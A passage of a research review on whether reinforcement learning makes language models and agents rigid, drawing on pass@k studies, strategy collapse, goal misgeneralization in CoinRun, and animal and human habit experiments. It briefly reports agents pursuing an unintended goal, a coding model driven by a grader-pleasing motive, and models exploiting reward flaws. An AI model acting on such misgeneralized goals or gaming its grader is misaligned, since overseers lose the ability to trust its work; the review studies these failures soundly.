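where C counts the ways to choose a group. Two correct answers in 256 samples give a pass@128 of 75%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the starting models solved more when both had many attempts. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, one 7-billion-parameter model could solve 23 before RL and 19 after, all of them among those 23. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the starting models' success. The team read a starting model's reasoning on 25 school-level problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution to 24 of them.

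They also followed one model as it trained on 2,000 competition problems, testing it on others of the same kind:

| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 (%) | New problems, pass@1 (%) | New problems, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 training steps improved the model's performance almost as much on new problems as on the training problems. Over the next 300, it gained 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, and the share of new problems it could solve at all fell by more than 4 points. Reduced randomness in the model's answers doesn't fully explain this decline. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling randomness until its entropy matched the starting model's, it still solved fewer problems than the starting model. Training with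 32 attempts per problem instead of 8 helped only slightly.

### Winner-take-all learning across problems

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the cause in how training on one problem affects the others. They used RL to train two Qwen2.5-Math models and a small Llama model on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Before training, they had each model write four solutions to each problem, and during training they tracked the probability of the correct ones. These probabilities fell, as learning to solve some problems made the models less likely to produce correct solutions to others. The researchers call this negative interference, and its size correlated strongly with the drop in pass@128.

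Interference does the most harm to problems that the model rarely solves. Most of the successful attempts, and so most of the learning signal, often come from problems it already solves, which leaves the rarely solved ones with little signal to counteract the interference. The result is winner-take-all learning, in which the model improves on what it was already good at and gets worse at the rest.

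One of their examples looks a lot like brittleness. Qwen2.5-Math models can solve a problem by writing code or by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language worked better on the training problems, and RL shifted the models towards it. On Minerva, a test of quantitative science problems, code had worked better before RL, but the models abandoned it there too and did worse on problems they had been solving with code. Average accuracy on Minerva still rose, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model's pass@256 (the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts) fell from 70.7% to 65.1%.

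To counter this narrowing, Nguyen and colleagues trained only on problems where the model's single most likely answer was wrong. They also replaced the usual KL penalty with one averaged over the starting model's outputs, which discourages the model from dropping old solutions. Ordinary GRPO lowered pass@k at large *k* in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test. The new method raised it above the starting model's in 9 of the 12, with similar accuracy on single attempts, so RL can be done without this narrowing.

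### The reply, and where the dispute stands

A fall in pass@k doesn't prove that RL taught nothing new, because larger losses on some problems can outweigh gains on others. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They point out that one success in eight attempts suggests a success rate of about 1/8, at which pass@256 is already indistinguishable from 100%. Further training on that problem, which they call overtraining, can't expand what the model can solve, but it can keep concentrating probability on the favoured solution.

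Their own run made 20 passes through about 7,500 problems. The share that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%, so most of the training went to problems it had nearly mastered. Between the 5th pass and the 20th, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose slightly, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model learned to solve some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts, mostly early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number.

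Yuan and colleagues then trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, from which GRPO would learn nothing. They gave every failed attempt a negative score, which makes the model less likely to repeat those attempts, and pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult tests. A refined version that weights problems by how much they could still add to coverage raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. The test has only 30 problems, so the refined version solved three more than the starting model and GRPO solved two fewer.

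Other replies rely on longer training or a better choice of problems. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) recounts the argument by ProRL's developers that prolonged RL solves problems that extensive sampling from the starting model does not. However, *The Invisible Leash* found that few of the answers a ProRL model could reach were new. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the RL version of a small model solved 29 problems on the first try that the starting model failed on its first try, but the starting model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Longer training did add modest reasoning gains in models with room to improve.

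*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these results, using experiments that controlled what the models saw in pretraining. RL raised pass@128 only when pretraining had covered the task lightly and the RL problems were at the edge of the model's ability. Standard mathematics tests do not meet the first condition. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still described whether RL teaches new abilities as debated.

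The argument for rigidity depends less on that question than on the loss of solutions, which Yue's and Yuan's teams both report. In these small models, standard training keeps removing solutions long after accuracy has stopped improving.

### Strategy collapse and the KL anchor

Narrowing can also destroy accuracy. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained two Qwen models and a Phi model, with 4 to 7 billion parameters, using 16 attempts per problem. They tried GRPO, two related methods, and GRPO with either of two penalties for moving away from the starting model. In several runs, accuracy improved for a while and then abruptly collapsed.

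Huang and colleagues define a strategy as a group of attempts that training strengthens or weakens together. On a standard mathematics test, these groups roughly matched the solution methods a person would recognise. The researchers explain collapse with two theorems. The first is that, under certain assumptions about learning rates and answer lengths, GRPO-style training concentrates nearly all the probability for a problem on one strategy. The second is that a model needs some minimum number of strategies across its problems to stay accurate, so its accuracy must fall if training pushes it below that minimum. The second theorem applies only to problems with varied answers, so it doesn't cover GPQA, a science test with four options per question, where concentration need not cause a collapse.

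In one example, a collapsed model had to find the eighth term of the sequence 125/9, 25/3, 5, 3. It chose the right formula and correctly reached 273,375/703,125, which equals 243/625, but then answered 9/25. This is a single output, but it suggests that a model can keep following a method after losing the ability to finish it.

The proposed remedy, Mesh Learning, gives better evidence that strategies matter. Before training, another language model writes four different approaches to each problem. The model in training attempts the problem with each one, and a penalty keeps any approach from growing much faster than the others. On the 2026 AIME, Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% with this method and 43.3% with GRPO. The score stayed at 43.3% when the team supplied the four approaches without the penalty, because training could still favour one of them.

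Even the successful model became rigid in a narrower sense. Mesh Learning preserved the choice between methods, but each method became nearly fixed. In ten attempts at the sequence problem, the model used one method three times and another seven times, and attempts with the same method were more than 95% alike.

Penalties for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent collapse. Huang and colleagues prove that a fixed penalty can't prevent it when the best strategy's reward advantage is large enough relative to the penalty's strength. The grader-pleasing motive took over in the coding example at β = 0.02 for the same reason.

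The KL anchor may even add to the narrowing, if *SAGE* is right that it concentrates learning on dominant strategies. In an experiment by Yue and colleagues that fits this claim, adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Nguyen and colleagues point to the form of the penalty, which penalises a model only slightly for abandoning a method. This is a problem for the conservative view, because the anchor meant to preserve a model's motivations may help to eliminate its alternatives. The evidence is thin, though. An exact optimum would keep equally rewarded methods in their original proportions, so any extra narrowing must arise during training, and one comparison with a weak penalty doesn't show how. *SAGE* keeps the anchor, since models may exploit flaws in the reward without it, but changes it where the model is uncertain, to encourage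 less common strategies.

### When an agent learns the wrong goal

A rigid goal could be worse than rigid methods, because a capable agent can pursue the wrong goal very effectively. In the classic demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents from scratch on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent's skills carry over to a new setting but it uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal.

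A success rate can hide this failure, because an agent running to the right will hit many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50%.

That agent had trained on 100,000 levels that varied in almost everything except where the coin was relative to the end. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coins were spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent could then handle coins placed anywhere. Agents needed more variety in a maze, where Langosco and colleagues trained them to find cheese in the top right corner. They kept using the cheese's location as a guide until the region where it could appear was quite large.

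More varied attempts at each level wouldn't have fixed CoinRun. The coin was at the end whatever route an agent took, so the reward couldn't distinguish getting the coin from reaching the end of the level. Training needed levels that placed the coin elsewhere. When the rewards fit more than one goal, the network's own tendencies determine which one it learns. For example, agents trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line.

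Exploration within a problem helps in a different way. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an exploring agent learns about places off its best route, and a new environment may put it in one of them. Their method steers the agent towards situations where it is uncertain. Among methods that estimate the value of each action, it was the first to match the best results on Procgen, the collection of games that includes CoinRun.

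These agents had no training before RL. A language model is pretrained on text about many situations that it never encounters in RL, so after narrow exploration it should cope better with unfamiliar situations than a game-playing agent. But even if pretraining teaches it what a coin is, RL could still train it either to seek coins or to reach the end of the level.

### Which goals survive further training

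Language models go through several stages of training, and a later stage may reward something different from an earlier one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens to goals when this occurs. They trained small networks to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on only one goal, and others went through a second stage with a new goal. In their main analysis, they then tested 108 agents in mazes with two objects. The tests covered all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes that no agent had trained on.

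The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Scores fitted to some of an agent's choices correctly predicted which object it would favour in about 90% of the other pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Goals from the first stage also persisted after the second, even when the second stage did not reward them.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the rewarded object's value until it reaches a target, then stops. Suppose the target is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn.

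| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 1 | 2 | 3 |

After training on the red cross, a black cross is already worth 2, so the second stage adds only 2 more, split between "black" and "cross". An agent trained in that order would tend to choose a red ring over a black ring, even though its latest training rewarded only black objects. Training in the opposite order reverses the preference. In the real agents, existing values did inhibit new ones, and order did matter. But order explained only a small part of the overall variation, since a version of the model that left it out predicted the agents' choices almost as well.

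This result can support either view of RL. If an earlier goal already leads to the rewarded behaviour, later training puts little pressure on the agent to form a new one. That persistence is useful for preserving pretrained motivations, but it is a fault when the earlier goal no longer fits. However, the agents were small image-processing networks with one training run for each sequence of goals, and their early goals came from RL rather than from imitating human text.

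### From lost methods to rigid motives

A model that has lost nine of its ten ways to prove a theorem may still be trying to prove the theorem. The argument that narrow methods lead to rigid motives must therefore also assume that the training that removes alternatives weakens the link between what the model does and what it is trying to achieve.

If the coding model that always edits the named function switches to the configuration file when told the fault is there, its method was narrow but its aim is intact. If it keeps editing the function, it may be following a routine, or it may just be bad at configuration files. The evidence for a routine would be clearer if the model still made the edit after the user had said that the old behaviour was correct and should stay, because the user would no longer want the result.

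The mathematics experiments contain no such change, because the correct answer was worth the same throughout. CoinRun comes closer, but its agents may have been pursuing the end of the level from the start, so their failure doesn't show that repetition made a good goal rigid.

The most plausible source of the missing premise is negative interference, in which training on one set of problems makes correct solutions to others less likely. This training might also make a model less likely to check whether its usual fix is still wanted. Nguyen and colleagues measured interference in solutions to mathematics problems, and it is an open question whether it extends to such checks.

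## Habits in overtrained animals

Experiments on rats test more directly whether repetition can separate an action from its purpose. An experimenter teaches a rat to work for a food, makes the rat dislike that food, and sees whether it keeps working. In the best-known results, briefly trained rats slow down, while overtrained rats, which were rewarded for the response long after they had learned it, keep pressing a lever for pellets they would refuse to eat. In later work, the amount of training looks less decisive. Some of it suggests that the number of responses an animal can choose from also matters, which bears most closely on the dispute about exploration.

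### How outcome devaluation works

The test, called outcome devaluation, has three stages. First, a hungry rat learns that pressing a lever delivers a food pellet. Next, with no lever available, the experimenter makes the pellets unwanted. The experimenter may feed the rat pellets until it is full, or repeatedly let it eat some and then inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it sick, until it rejects them. Finally, the experimenter returns the lever, but pressing it no longer delivers pellets.

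Sickness might make a rat sluggish whether or not it still wants the pellets, so the test needs a control group. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the usual design, in which a second group gets the same pellets and injections but on separate days, so it never links the two. If the first group presses less than the second, the pressing depended on wanting the pellet, and psychologists call it a goal-directed action. If the two groups press equally, psychologists usually conclude that the pressing is a habit, meaning that the situation triggers it even though the pellet has lost its value.

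The final stage has to be run without pellets. If pellets kept coming, a rat pressing out of habit would soon get food it disliked and could learn to stop, so a drop in pressing would show only that the rat learns from bad results. Without pellets, it can't learn this during the test. It will hold back only if it combines two things it learned separately: that the lever brings pellets and that the pellets are now disgusting.

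The drawback is that pressing fades anyway once it stops paying. Experimenters therefore keep the test short and look at the difference between groups.

### One lever and many repetitions

Adams (1982) compared rats that had made 100 food-rewarded lever presses with rats that had made 500. Devaluing the food reduced pressing in the first group, but the second group pressed at about the same rate whether or not their food had lost its value.

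Thrailkill and Bouton (2015) also found a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. It weakened when they tested the rats in a different chamber, so the original chamber was helping to trigger it. A habit that persists after it stops serving a purpose may therefore be less rigid than it seems, because it can still fade when the surroundings change. According to Bouton, habits depend on context more than goal-directed actions do, and a change of context or an unexpected reward can restore goal-directed control. He concludes that habit learning suppresses goal-directed control without erasing it.

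Habits were much harder to produce when Thrailkill, Bouton and their colleagues let rats earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was playing. They trained groups for 4, 22 or 66 sessions. Even the rats with the longest training, which included about 1,054 rewarded presses, pressed less once they disliked the pellets.

The team then noticed that only about half of the tones had brought any reward. In a further experiment, some rats could earn a pellet during every tone and others during only half of them, with the total number of rewarded presses held equal. Habits formed when every tone could bring a pellet, but not when only half could. The same difference appeared with 6-second tones, but when the signal was a lever sliding into the chamber, habits formed under both arrangements. The number of repetitions therefore predicts habit formation poorly, and so far no other single variable has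 replaced it as a predictor.

### Ratio and interval schedules

Habit formation also depends on which presses are rewarded. A ratio schedule gives food after a certain number of presses, while an interval schedule gives food only for the first press after a certain time has passed. With comparable amounts of training, interval schedules usually produce habits more readily.

A rat has much less to gain from working harder on an interval schedule. Suppose a pellet becomes available one minute, on average, after the last one, and the rat presses *r* times a minute at random moments. Once a pellet is ready, the rat takes an average of 1/*r* minutes to collect it, so

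pellets per minute = 1 / (1 + 1/*r*).

On an interval schedule, an animal earns 0.91 pellets a minute at 10 presses a minute and 0.97 at 30, so tripling its pressing raises the reward rate by 6%. On a ratio schedule of one pellet per 20 presses, the same change triples the reward rate, from 0.5 to 1.5 pellets a minute. The leading theory of habit formation builds on this difference.

An animal trained on different schedules in different settings can form a habit in one setting without losing goal-directed control in general. *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, a review of the field's methods by Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, describes a 2013 experiment by Gremel and Costa in which mice pressed the same lever for the same pellets on a ratio schedule in one setting and an interval schedule in another. The same mouse's pressing could be goal-directed in one setting and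 habitual in the other.

### Two levers and two foods

All the rats that formed habits in these experiments had one rewarded response. Colwill and Rescorla (1985) trained rats on two responses, each earning a different food. After extensive training, the rats still cut back on the response whose food had lost its value.

Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) tested whether this was because of the two responses or just the two foods. Some of their rats had two levers at once, each delivering a different food on an interval schedule that averaged 60 seconds. Others had one lever that delivered one food, while the second food arrived whatever they did. Both groups trained for a long time and received similar amounts of each food. The rats with two levers remained goal-directed, but the rats with one lever formed a habit even though they had also received two foods.

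This is the animal result closest to the worry about narrow exploration. Long training did less to make behaviour rigid when the rat could keep trying another action with a different result. The match is imperfect because rats with two levers also pressed more slowly, so the groups may have differed in how often they had repeated each response as well as in whether they had a choice.

Holland (2004) found that rats trained extensively on two levers stayed goal-directed if the levers delivered different foods but not if they delivered the same food. If that holds generally, variety in methods might do little to prevent habits when every method earns the same reward. This would apply to the coding model, since every program that passes the tests gets the same score.

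More recently, *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues, 2025) trained rats on two levers presented one at a time, so the rats had two responses but never chose between them. In the first experiment, each lever delivered a different food, on average every 15 seconds for one group of 12 rats and every 90 seconds for another. Over 15 sessions, the frequently rewarded group earned about 700 rewards on each lever, and the other group earned about 235. After devaluation, the rats with sparse rewards pressed less for the devalued food, while the rats with frequent rewards showed no significant change.

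The frequently rewarded rats had also earned three times as much food, so the second experiment gave them fewer rewards in total, about 235 per lever compared with about 700 for the sparsely rewarded rats. Both groups stayed goal-directed. In these experiments, habits seemed to form only when rewards were both numerous and frequent.

| Experiment | Training | Rewards per response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
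| Adams | One lever | 100 | Goal-directed |
| Adams | One lever | 500 | Habit |
| Thrailkill and Bouton | One lever | About 360 | Habit |
| Thrailkill and colleagues | One lever, during 30-second tones | About 1,054 | Goal-directed |
| Hu and colleagues | Two alternating levers, frequent rewards | About 235 | Goal-directed |
| Hu and colleagues | Two alternating levers, frequent rewards | About 700 | Habit |
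| Hu and colleagues | Two alternating levers, sparse rewards | About 235 | Goal-directed |
| Hu and colleagues | Two alternating levers, sparse rewards | About 700 | Goal-directed |

Only one of the two-lever groups showed a habit, and that result is the least certain in the table. In the first experiment, devaluation had a significant effect in one group and not in the other, but the difference between the groups was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.09).

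In their third experiment, Hu and colleagues used the same pellets for both levers and still found goal-directed control, which seems to conflict with Holland's result. However, the levers delivered pellets at different rates, which may have helped the rats tell them apart. The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed both levers much less but didn't stop entirely, even though none would still eat the pellets. The researchers attribute the remaining presses to habit. If they are right, one animal's pressing can be partly habitual and partly goal-directed, and calling it "goal-directed" means only that devaluation reduced it.

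Having a second response available doesn't always prevent habits. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training* (Bar Or and Klavir, 2021), mice overtrained with two levers and two rewards became habitual. *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting* reports that rats can also choose between a drug and another reward out of habit, perhaps because they valued one option much more. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which lights or tones signalled which of two levers would be rewarded, and the rats' choices stopped depending on the value of the food.

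The setting also affects whether habits form. According to *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats trained extensively on one of two actions can form a habit for that action if each action has its own context, but rats trained extensively on both in the same place don't seem to form habits. An animal that always knows which response its situation calls for may have little to decide, even with two responses available.

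### Training that makes rats more goal-directed

More training can make an animal more sensitive to what its actions produce, which should not happen if repetition steadily turns actions into habits. In an experiment that Hu and colleagues discuss, rats pressed a single lever that delivered a reward every 15 or every 45 seconds on average. After moderate training, devaluing the reward reduced pressing only on the 15-second schedule. After longer training, it reduced pressing on the 45-second schedule too.

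One possible reason is that a rat needs enough rewards to learn what the lever does. Until then, it doesn't firmly connect pressing with the food, so it can't hold back because of the food. Hu and colleagues suspect that goal-directed control appears first on such a schedule and that habit eventually replaces it.

Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained groups of 10 or 11 rats on a 60-second interval schedule. Devaluation reduced pressing after 8 days of training, but not after 2 or 16. A researcher would therefore conclude that training builds goal-directed control if they compared only days 2 and 8, but that training destroys it if they compared only days 8 and 16. Overtraining can't explain the insensitivity on day 2, even though the test result was the same as on day 16.

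Some actions never seem to become habits. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a review of studies in people and animals, notes that many experiments found no habit even after extensive training.

### Attempts to create habits in people

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues first reported the overtraining effect in humans. People pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack. After training, they ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The 16 people with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, while being full of it had less effect on how much the 15 people with three days pressed.

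*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce such an effect. The last two repeated Tricomi's procedure closely, but without the scanner.

| Task | How the outcome lost its value | People | Least training | Most training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | Experimenter disconnected the electrode on one wrist | 74 | 2 trials per cue | 33 trials per cue |
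| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | Experimenter removed one earpiece | 72 | 4 trials per cue | 96 trials per cue, over two days |
| Press a key to win coins on a screen | Some coins began to cost points | 43 | 32 trials per cue | 160 trials per cue, over three days |
| Press a key for M&Ms or Fritos | People ate one snack until they wanted no more | 64 | One day, about 1,900 presses | Three days, about 8,600 presses |
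| Press a key for M&Ms or popcorn | People ate one snack until they wanted no more | 51 | 16 blocks on one day | 96 blocks over three days |

People generally adapted well. In the shock experiment, they cut their responses by 74% on the side where the shock was no longer possible and by only 2% on the other. The result closest to a training effect came from the noise experiment, but it narrowly missed significance. It also didn't follow the predicted order, because people with 96 trials per cue were no less sensitive to the change than people with 4.

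The M&M and Frito experiment gives the clearest comparison with Tricomi's. After one day of training, people slowed by 0.24 presses a second for the snack they had just filled up on and sped up by 0.42 for the other. After three days, they slowed by 0.40 and sped up by 0.44. On average, the gap between the two snacks was a little larger in the overtrained group. The data favoured, by a factor of about four, a model in which training made no difference to sensitivity.

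De Wit's team had small groups. In 2022, *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression*, by Pool, Gera and colleagues, reported a larger test. Four laboratories repeated Tricomi's procedure outside a scanner, with 306 people in five samples, and registered the main analysis in advance. Devaluation reduced pressing on average in every sample, and in none were people with three days of training significantly less sensitive to it than people with one day.

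The people behind that average fell into two groups. About a third adjusted strongly when a snack lost its appeal, and the rest adjusted little or not at all. The second group made up 68% of people after one day of training and 71% after three. Pool and colleagues suggest that the task may create habits so quickly that most people already have one after a day, in which case more training would change little. It's also possible that many people kept pressing because it was easy and they saw no reason to stop.

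An exploratory analysis of the 199 people who had completed questionnaires gave a possible explanation for the conflicting results. People who reported little anxiety and worry became less sensitive to devaluation with more training, as Tricomi's participants had, while people who reported a lot were insensitive from the start. Anxious people may be less likely to volunteer for a brain scan, so Tricomi's participants could have been unusually calm. The analysis was not part of the registered plan and shows only a correlation, so this explanation still needs to be tested.

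These failures weigh against a simple rule that more repetition makes human behaviour more habitual. They are weaker evidence about people who have only one response available. All five of de Wit's experiments, and the four-laboratory study, trained people on two responses with different outcomes, an arrangement that often keeps rats goal-directed. De Wit and colleagues make a similar point, noting that participants in their first three experiments could always choose which pedal or key to press. Having two responses can't fully explain the failures, though, because Tricomi's participants had two as well.

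Another possibility is that people form habits but override them when they have time to think. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Hardwick and colleagues and by Luque and colleagues in which overtraining did make people less flexible when they had to respond quickly. But in De Wit's coin task, people had one second per response, and extra training still made no difference.

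### What insensitivity to devaluation can mean

Researchers disagree about these results partly because they disagree about the test. To show that an action is goal-directed, an experimenter needs to find that the animal responds differently for wanted and unwanted outcomes. If no difference appears, that is taken as evidence of a habit. Watson and colleagues point out that this can happen for many reasons. The animal may be confused, may never have learned what its response produces, or may be trying things out because the rewards have stopped. Animal experiments are also often small, so a real difference can fail to reach statistical significance.

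Researchers can also influence the result without meaning to when they choose how much of the test to analyze. The difference between responding for wanted and unwanted outcomes is usually largest at the start and shrinks as unrewarded responding declines, so an analysis of the first few minutes is more likely to find goal-directed control than an analysis of the whole session.

The method of devaluation can make an animal look more or less habitual than it is. If the outcome hasn't lost enough of its value, a goal-directed animal will keep working for it and look habitual, a problem that Vázquez-Millán and colleagues examine. Feeding an animal until it is full may instead hide a habit formed in training. Watson and colleagues note that being full is a change of state, which may work like a change of context and restore goal-directed control during the test. Tricomi and the teams that repeated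 the snack task all used this feeding method.

These objections apply least to experiments that compare groups given the same devaluation and the same test, because a weak aversion or a badly chosen time window should affect every group. Adams's comparison of 100 and 500 rewarded presses is one example. Others compare one lever with two, or tones that always brought reward with tones that brought it half the time. Hu and colleagues also checked for an aversion by letting the rats earn food again after the unrewarded test. Even the rats that had seemed habitual then pressed less for the devalued food, so they did dislike it.

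These controlled comparisons suggest that at least some overtraining effects are not faults of the test. Under some conditions, a few hundred rewards for a single response can leave a rat working for food it doesn't want. But when rats were trained for a long time with either one lever or two, only those with one lever formed a habit. Having another response that leads to a different result may therefore matter as much as how often the animal repeats the first.

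## Perseveration and stereotyped behaviour in animals

A devaluation test changes the food but not the lever. In the opposite case, an animal still wants the food, but its usual action no longer brings it. Psychologists call it perseveration if the animal keeps repeating that action.

A perseverating rat may be fully goal-directed, even though perseveration can look just like a habit. In both cases, the animal does something that no longer gets it anything it wants. If a rat keeps returning to an empty bowl because it still expects food there, it would stop as soon as it came to dislike the food. A rat that presses a lever out of habit would keep pressing even after the food had become disgusting, but it might stop quickly once the lever no longer delivered food.

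*Role Played by the Passage of Time in Reversal Learning* reports how the same 12 rats responded to two changes. The experimenters swapped the correct responses to two signals and, once the rats had learned the swap, let them eat one food until they no longer wanted it. The rats favoured the newly correct responses and those that earned a food they still wanted. These rats adjusted to both changes, but a rat could adjust to one without adjusting to the other.

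### One reversal, trial by trial

Reversal learning is the standard way to study perseveration. An animal learns which of two options is rewarded, and then the experimenter moves the reward to the other option. In *More rapid reversal learning following overtraining in the rat*, Dhawan, Tait and Brown (2019) gave 22 rats two bowls of scented digging material, one with a piece of breakfast cereal buried in it. The bowls differed in smell and in material, but only one of these features showed where the food was.

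Suppose the food is always in the bowl that smells of mint, whatever the material. Once a rat has chosen correctly six times in a row, the food moves without warning to the bowl that smells of cinnamon. The rat's next choices might go like this:

| Trial after the switch | Rat digs in | Food | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Mint | No | Perseveration |
| 4 | Cinnamon | Yes | Chance |
| 5 | Mint | No | Chance |
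| 6 to 11 | Cinnamon | Yes | Learned |

This rat takes 11 trials to reverse. Dhawan and colleagues count every error before the first success as perseveration, although a rat can't avoid the first error. They treat the rat as choosing at chance from the first success to the last error.

### Extra training can speed up reversal

In 1953, Reid reported that rats that kept practising a visual discrimination after they had mastered it later reversed it in fewer trials than rats that had stopped at mastery. If every reward simply strengthened the rewarded response, the extra training should have slowed the reversal. Fidura, in *The Effect of Overlearning on the Reversal*, a thesis on quail, notes that this overtraining reversal effect contradicts the assumptions of traditional stimulus–response theory.

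Dhawan and colleagues found the same effect. After mastering the first discrimination, 11 of their rats got 30 more trials, and nine of those rats made no errors in them. The other 11 went straight to the reversal.

| Average number of trials | 30 extra trials | No extra trials |
|---|---|---|
| Perseveration | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Chance | 1.2 | 8.7 |
| Total needed to reverse | 11.2 | 16.5 |

The six correct choices that end the stage account for nearly all the rest of both totals. The overtrained rats perseverated more than twice as long but finished about five trials sooner.

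On the second to fourth trials after the switch, overtrained rats that came to the newly correct bowl first left it to find the old one in 14 of 17 cases, while the other rats did so in 5 of 15. But after their first success with the new bowl, 7 of the 11 overtrained rats made no more errors, compared with 1 of the 11 others.

Dhawan and colleagues explain this by attention. A rat that has only just mastered the task may still respond to things that don't matter, such as the digging material. Extra practice teaches it that only smell matters. When mint no longer leads to a reward, the rat takes longer to give it up, but then switches to the other smell without testing irrelevant possibilities.

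The same focus on smell should slow learning when smell stops mattering. In a final stage, the rats got new bowls in which the previously irrelevant feature marked the food. Rats overtrained on smell took 14.5 trials to learn that the material now mattered, while rats without the extra training took 9.4. Rats that moved from material to smell showed no such difference, so the evidence for this slowdown is weaker than the evidence for faster reversal.

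The attention account also helps explain why the effect often fails to appear. Dhawan and colleagues cite a 1965 review in which Mackintosh noted that the effect is less likely in easy tasks, such as choosing between two places, than in harder ones, such as choosing between two visual patterns. A task is easy in this sense if the animal attends to the right feature from the start. A rat in a maze tends to use location by default, so it learns little from extra practice about what to attend to. In *Overlearning Reversal in Rats in Spatial Discriminations*, Tortora (1970) also defines a negative version of the effect, in which overtraining slows reversal.

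These results are the main animal evidence against the idea that more training makes behaviour more rigid, but they have limits. Thirty extra trials is very few compared with the hundreds of rewarded presses in the habit experiments. Dhawan's rats had also practised one reversal with other bowls before the experiment, so they had some experience of rules changing.

### Seventy ways to earn food

In reversal learning, only one of the two options is rewarded at any time. The psychologist Barry Schwartz instead studied what animals do when many different responses earn the same reward. In *Development Of Complex, Stereotyped Behavior In Pigeons* (1980), he gave 12 pigeons two keys and a five-by-five grid of lights. A peck on one key moved the light down a row, and a peck on the other moved it across a column. The bird got food when the light reached the opposite corner, which took four pecks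 on each key, in any order. A fifth peck on either key ended the trial without food.

Four left and four right pecks can be ordered in 70 ways (8!/(4! × 4!)), and every order earned the same food. Each pigeon still developed one dominant sequence, much as language models can collapse onto one strategy when several would earn the same reward.

A pigeon had good reason to settle on one sequence, though, because it could get food every time by repeating any correct one. If it picked a key at random for each peck, it would make four pecks on each key in only 27% of trials (70 in 256). When Schwartz stopped the food, the birds' sequences became much more varied, so they had not lost the ability to do anything else.

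In Schwartz's (1982) *Failure To Produce Response Variability With Reinforcement*, the rule changed so that a correct sequence earned pigeons food only if it differed from the previous one. Alternating between two sequences would have earned food on every trial. But the pigeons produced only a few sequences, and no pigeon earned more than half the available food, even after Schwartz had successfully trained them to alternate.

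Schwartz also tested whether a history of reward can make people worse at working out a rule. *Reinforcement-Induced Behavioral Stereotypy* (Schwartz, 1982) reports seven experiments in which 115 undergraduates had to press each of two keys four times. They fell into fixed sequences, as the pigeons had, unless they were told to find the rule behind the rewards. Students who had first been rewarded for successful sequences were later worse at finding rules, even when the later task no longer offered the rewards.

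Repetition could interfere with discovering a rule. Suppose the hidden rule is that a sequence must start on the left. A student who always presses left four times and then right four times will succeed every time, but those successes fit "end on the right" just as well. To tell the two rules apart, the student has to try a sequence that may fail. *The Experimental Synthesis Of Behavior* (Schwartz, 1988) describes four further experiments in which rewarding particular patterns hurt performance on later, quite different tasks.

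Steele, Hayes and Brownstein (1990), in *Reinforcement, stereotypy, and rule discovery*, did not find that rewarding a particular sequence harmed later rule discovery. They rewarded some students for pressing keys in a particular sequence, gave others rewards that didn't depend on what they pressed, and gave a third group no pretraining. All three groups later solved the same number of problems in the same number of trials. The two pretrained groups had also become equally repetitive, which suggests that repeated exposure to the task caused the repetition, rather than rewards for correct sequences. The harm to rule discovery is therefore much less certain than the tendency to settle into a routine.

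### Rewarding variation

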